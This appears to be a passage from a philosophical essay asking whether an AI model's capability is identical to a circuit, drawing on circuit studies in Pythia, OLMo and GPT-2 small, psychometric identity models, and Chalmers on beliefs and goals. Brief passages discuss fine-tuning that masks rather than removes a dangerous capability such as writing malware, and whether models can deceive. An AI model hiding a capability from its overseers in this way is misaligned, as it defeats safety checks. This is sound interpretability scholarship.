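*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of whole components with circuits made of single neurons. The component circuits were consistent within a task, but circuits for different tasks overlapped heavily, and ablating one task's circuit hurt performance on other tasks as much as on its own. Ablating a neuron circuit hurt performance on its own task far more than on any other, but few neurons recurred across a task.

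Both results make it harder to say that the capability is K. If K consists of components that serve many tasks equally, type identity nearly merges the capabilities for those tasks into one. If K consists of neurons, it changes from prompt to prompt, whereas a capability persists. A defender of type identity could reasonably include in the base every neuron that any suitable prompt activates, but that base would be much larger than the circuit for any one prompt.

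*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several circuits could each replicate a network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. This raises the problem of the vial with two poisons for type and token identity theories, whereas the higher-order theorist can allow that several circuits play the causal role. The finding supports the higher-order theory only weakly, because a circuit can replicate a network's outputs in a test without producing them in the intact network.

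### The same circuit in another network

If the capability is K itself, any network that contains K has the capability, even if it always fails at T. On the higher-order theory, the network has the capability only if K or something else in it would make it succeed at T.

A circuit that works in N can fail in another network for several reasons. It may receive information in a form it can't use, as a name-mover head would in a network that represented names differently, or later components may not respond to its output. Other components may also outweigh it, because all their contributions to the scores add up. Suppose K raises the right answer's lead by 3 and the rest of N lowers it by 1, so the right answer leads by 2. In a second network, where the other components lower the lead by 4, the wrong answer leads by 1 even though K contributes the same amount.

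Xu found something similar in Pythia 1B. On the task of recalling where a person lives, ablating five heads raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 86.4%. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token of a text, and Xu's explanation is that their output competed with the rest of the model's work on the task. So Pythia seems to contain most of what the task requires, along with heads that interfere. In OLMo 1B, the same selection method also picked out five heads that attend mainly to the first token, but ablating three of them made the model worse.

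We could make the third conclusion safer by counting more of N as part of K. The more we include, the surer we can be that K will work wherever it occurs, but the fewer other networks will contain it. If K includes everything in N that affects the answer, the conclusion will apply to little besides copies of N. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns of a practical version of this problem, in which an intervention that steers one model's behaviour may not work on another.

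Type identity doesn't remove the difficulty. If a network contains K but doesn't show the capability, a supporter of type identity can give either of McKitrick's replies about bonding α, that something masks the capability or that K was never the whole base. Someone who finds K in a new model still has to investigate which is true. If the skill is dangerous, it would be sensible to assume a mask at first, because a different prompt or a little fine-tuning might remove it.

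### A network without the circuit

Type identity implies that a network without K lacks the capability, but token identity and the higher-order theory do not. Even so, type identity gives a developer no more reassurance than the other theories. Suppose one model writes malware using K, and a second model lacks K but writes malware equally well by another method. Under type identity, the two models have different capabilities that produce the same results. The developer wants to know whether the second model would succeed, and the absence of K does not settle that under any of the theories.

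This possibility is plausible, since He and colleagues found different circuits in equally accurate networks. It can also arise within one network, if a backup takes over when someone deletes K.

To show that a model would fail, a developer would have to rule out every mechanism that could produce success, including ones nobody has seen before. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as open questions whether we can prove that a network lacks a specific dangerous mechanism and whether we can detect that fine-tuning has masked a capability rather than removed it. Finding K intact after fine-tuning would be good evidence that the capability was masked. Failing to find K would be weaker evidence that it was removed, because the network might have another mechanism that does the same job.

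The inference is more reliable within a narrow kind. If 50 networks of one kind each failed when an experimenter ablated K, we could reasonably expect another network of that kind to fail without K. But this is ordinary reasoning from a sample, and a higher-order theorist can use it just as well as someone who identifies the capability with K.

### The circuit for capability X

Xu draws a more radical conclusion from the differences between Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE. In Xu's view, the question "what is the circuit for capability X" is malformed for models of about a billion parameters, because it assumes there is one circuit to find. Xu compares it to asking for the protein for vision, when vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods see using different protein families.

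A question can be incomplete without being malformed. "Who is the treasurer?" is incomplete because the answer depends on which club we mean. Specifying the club wouldn't fix "Which member is the office of treasurer?", which is malformed because no person is an office.

On the higher-order theory, "Which circuit is capability X?" is malformed in the same way, because no circuit is a capability. "Which circuit realises capability X?" is incomplete until we specify a network. Similarly, on token identity, no type of circuit is the capability, but we can ask which circuit is a given network's instance of it. On kind-restricted identity, "Which circuit is capability X?" is incomplete rather than malformed, because it has an answer for each kind of network.

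If type identity is true, the question is complete as it stands. If networks with capability X have different circuits for it, then either "X" names several capabilities, as Heil would say, or type identity is false. In that case, the question has a false presupposition. This is closest to what Xu has in mind.

Researchers who ask for the circuit for a capability usually mean the circuit that produces it. Their question is incomplete unless it specifies both the network and the criterion for what counts as a circuit. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, for example, has 26 heads by one criterion and three by another. Even with both specified, there may be no single answer if the network has two mechanisms that are each sufficient to produce the capability.

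The completed question sometimes has a good answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Ferrando and Costa-jussà's finding that the circuit for subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B was highly consistent between English and Spanish. They also cite a study of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, in which individual components sometimes changed during training but the overall algorithm remained stable and tended to recur in models of different sizes. At the level of the overall algorithm, the question can have one answer for a whole family of models.

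Xu's results don't exclude a shared algorithm either because, as Xu acknowledges, they don't identify what information the heads carry or explain why the models differ. The comparison with vision has a similar weakness. Vertebrates and insects both detect light with opsins, a family of proteins with a common ancestor, so a biologist could give one answer for both at a coarse enough level of description.

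Xu suggests asking instead about the class of solutions and its structure. Xu hypothesizes that mixture-of-experts models build many of their skills on previous-token heads, which were the most important group in OLMoE on three of the four tasks. Kind-restricted identity depends on such regularities. So far, the evidence for the hypothesis comes from a single model, and on the greater-than task the previous-token heads mattered only slightly more than the heads chosen for that task.

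### Testing identity with correlations

Psychologists have tried to test similar theories by comparing many individuals. In 2011, Rogier Kievit and colleagues translated two theories about the mind and the brain, identity theory and supervenience theory, into statistical models. According to supervenience theory, people can't differ in a trait such as intelligence without differing in their brains, though people with different brains can have the trait to the same degree.

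We can restate both models for networks. Let $\eta$ be a capability that varies from one network to another. We measure it with behavioural tests, $b_j$, and with internal measures, $n_k$, such as how strongly certain heads attend to a repeated name. For simplicity, every variable has mean 0 and variance 1.

In the identity model, all the measures are effects of one variable. If $x_i$ is a measure of either kind,

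$$x_i = \lambda_i\eta + \varepsilon_i.$$

The loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly measure $i$ reflects the capability, and $\varepsilon_i$ is an error unrelated to the capability and to the other errors, so any two measures $i$ and $j$ have a correlation of $\lambda_i\lambda_j$.

In the realisation model, the internal measures jointly determine the capability, which then affects the behavioural tests:

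$$\eta = \sum_k \gamma_k n_k + \zeta, \qquad b_j = \lambda_j\eta + \varepsilon_j.$$

Here $\gamma_k$ is the weight of each internal measure, and $\zeta$ is whatever those measures leave out. Two behavioural tests again have a correlation of $\lambda_i\lambda_j$. If $r_{km}$ is the correlation between internal measures $n_k$ and $n_m$, the correlation between $n_k$ and a behavioural test $b_j$ is

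$$\lambda_j\sum_m \gamma_m r_{km}.$$

The model doesn't restrict $r_{km}$, so the internal measures can be strongly correlated or uncorrelated. Two networks can also have the same $\eta$ but different internal measures, which is the statistical counterpart of multiple realisation.

Suppose that two behavioural tests each have a loading of 0.8. In the identity model, let two internal measures each have a loading of 0.6. In the realisation model, let the two internal measures be uncorrelated and each have a weight of 0.6. The models then predict these correlations:

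| Pair of measures | Identity model | Realisation model |
|---|---|---|
| Two behavioural tests | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| A behavioural test and an internal measure | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Two internal measures | 0.36 | 0 |

The two models' predictions differ only for the correlation between the two internal measures. If that correlation were 0.36, the realisation model could also fit the data, with weights of about 0.44 instead of 0.6. Any correlations that fit the identity model also fit the realisation model, because the realisation model allows the internal measures to correlate in any way. The data could therefore refute the identity model without refuting the realisation model, but not the reverse. At best, the identity model fits equally well with fewer adjustable parameters.

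The realisation model needs the behavioural tests. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* explains that a model containing only a variable and the measures that determine it has more unknowns than the data can settle. The usual remedy is to add at least two measures that the variable affects.

A test on networks would need many separately trained networks that differ in capability. The thirty parity networks that He and colleagues trained would be unsuitable because they all scored 100%, and nothing can correlate with a score that never varies. The internal measures would have to mean the same thing in every network, which rules out "the output of head 9 in layer 9". They would also have to be independent of the behavioural tests, so the fall in accuracy after an ablation would not qualify, because it depends partly on the network's original accuracy.

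With six networks, a correlation has to be above about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. An experimenter would need about 60 networks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.36. Pooling networks of different sizes could also mislead, since large networks may score higher than small ones on nearly every measure. Two measures could then be correlated in the whole sample but not among networks of the same size.

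### What a good fit would leave open

According to a summary by IOPS, a Dutch graduate school for psychometrics, Kievit's later work concluded that supervenience theory best fits theory and data. Even if the same were true of networks, we would learn little from it about whether capabilities are identical to their bases.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett disputes the identity model. In *Bridging Token Identity Theory and Supervenience Theory Through Psychological Construction* (2011), she points out that if a mental state simply is a brain state, no hidden variable is needed to cause both the neural and the behavioural measures. The neural measures add up to an estimate of the brain state, and the brain state causes the behaviour. The neural measures needn't correlate with one another on this version of identity theory, so a lack of correlation wouldn't refute it.

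Barrett's objection is convincing for networks. The S-inhibition heads and the name-mover heads are both part of the base of GPT-2 small's indirect-object ability. In another set of networks, those with strong S-inhibition heads might be no more likely than the rest to have strong name-movers, just as cars with powerful engines needn't have good tyres. A supporter of type identity could still identify the ability with the whole structure.

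Strong correlations wouldn't refute the higher-order theory either. Networks with similar training might all develop the same mechanism, which would make their internal measures rise and fall together. A network could still have the capability by other means, and that possibility is enough for the argument from rigid designators.

Evidence for supervenience also doesn't favor any of the theories in the table, because they are all compatible with it. If a capability is its base, for example, networks can't differ in the capability without differing in their bases. Barrett similarly finds token identity hard to distinguish from supervenience as a model of measurements. But she thinks the evidence counts against type identity for categories such as fear. Researchers have described separate brain circuits for freezing, being easily startled and avoiding danger, and none of these is the circuit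 for fear. Heil could reply, as he does about elasticity, that "fear" is a loose word for several states.

Researchers may also prefer one of the statistical models for reasons unrelated to metaphysics. *The multiple indicator multiple cause model for cognitive neuroscience* recommends a model that has the same form as the realisation model, partly because it is better at detecting relations between brain and behaviour, even in small samples. That is a good reason to use the model, but it isn't evidence about whether a trait is identical to its basis.

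*HIT on the Psychometric Approach* (2011) agrees with Kievit and colleagues that theories of identity and supervenience should be relevant to working scientists, but rejects their way of making them relevant. "HIT" stands for heuristic identity theory, which treats identity as a working assumption. If two brains with different organisation seem to have the same psychological capacity, researchers should look hard for a difference in what the capacity enables each to do, and settle for supervenience only if they find none. This advice doesn't require believing that type identity is true, and it is useful to anyone who finds different circuits in two networks with the same score, since the networks may make different mistakes.

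### From mechanisms to beliefs and goals

Some capabilities are harder to connect with a circuit because we describe them in psychological terms. Deceiving someone, for instance, involves at least trying to make them believe something false. We couldn't determine whether a model can do that from a list of attention heads that copy and suppress words.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes studying a system's algorithms, including its circuits, from studying what the system represents. He argues that knowing which concepts are active isn't enough. A system using the concepts of killing and of humans might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. We also need to know the representation's role, because representing an earthquake as something that has happened is very different from having one as a goal.

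Chalmers therefore wants researchers to identify a system's beliefs and goals, or states enough like them to explain what it does. He allows that even a thermostat may represent the temperature and have the goal of changing it. Some of these states are dispositional, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, and he suggests a network would store them in its weights. Others are occurrent, meaning active at a particular time, and the network's activations would encode them.

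Chalmers finds a precedent in what philosophers in the 1970s called radical interpretation. Lewis imagined knowing all the physical facts about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Donald Davidson set a similar problem but gave the interpreter only facts about behaviour. Lewis's version is closer to studying a network, since every weight and activation is available. But a researcher would still need principles that connect those numbers with beliefs and goals, and finding another circuit wouldn't supply them.

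Williams and colleagues raise the same difficulty about deception, asking whether present models have the cognitive states that lying requires. They also doubt that a network has one true division into parts. When researchers use sparse autoencoders to find a network's features, the number they find depends on how they set up the method. Many people regard this as a flaw, but Williams and colleagues reply that scientists routinely explain a thing at several levels. One explanation can treat a neuron's firing as a simple step, while another explains the firing by the opening and closing of channels in the cell. They think we should judge a division into parts by how well it helps us understand, predict and change what the network does.

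A supporter of type identity can accept this and still identify a capability with a mechanism. Whether two things are identical can't depend on what we want to explain, but the supporter can say that the explanations at different levels all describe one structure. Williams and colleagues advise on which description to use, and people who disagree about what a capability is can all accept that advice.

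*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is about how researchers get from observations inside a network to claims about mechanisms. It compares this work with neuroscience, where it finds similar obstacles, and proposes five principles for making such inferences more rigorous. It argues that a precise account of a mechanism in a model can suggest hypotheses about the world outside the model, but that establishing them requires evidence from that world. If we knew exactly how GPT-2 small arrives at "Mary", we could ask whether people also find the right name by suppressing the one they have heard twice, but we would have to study people to find out.
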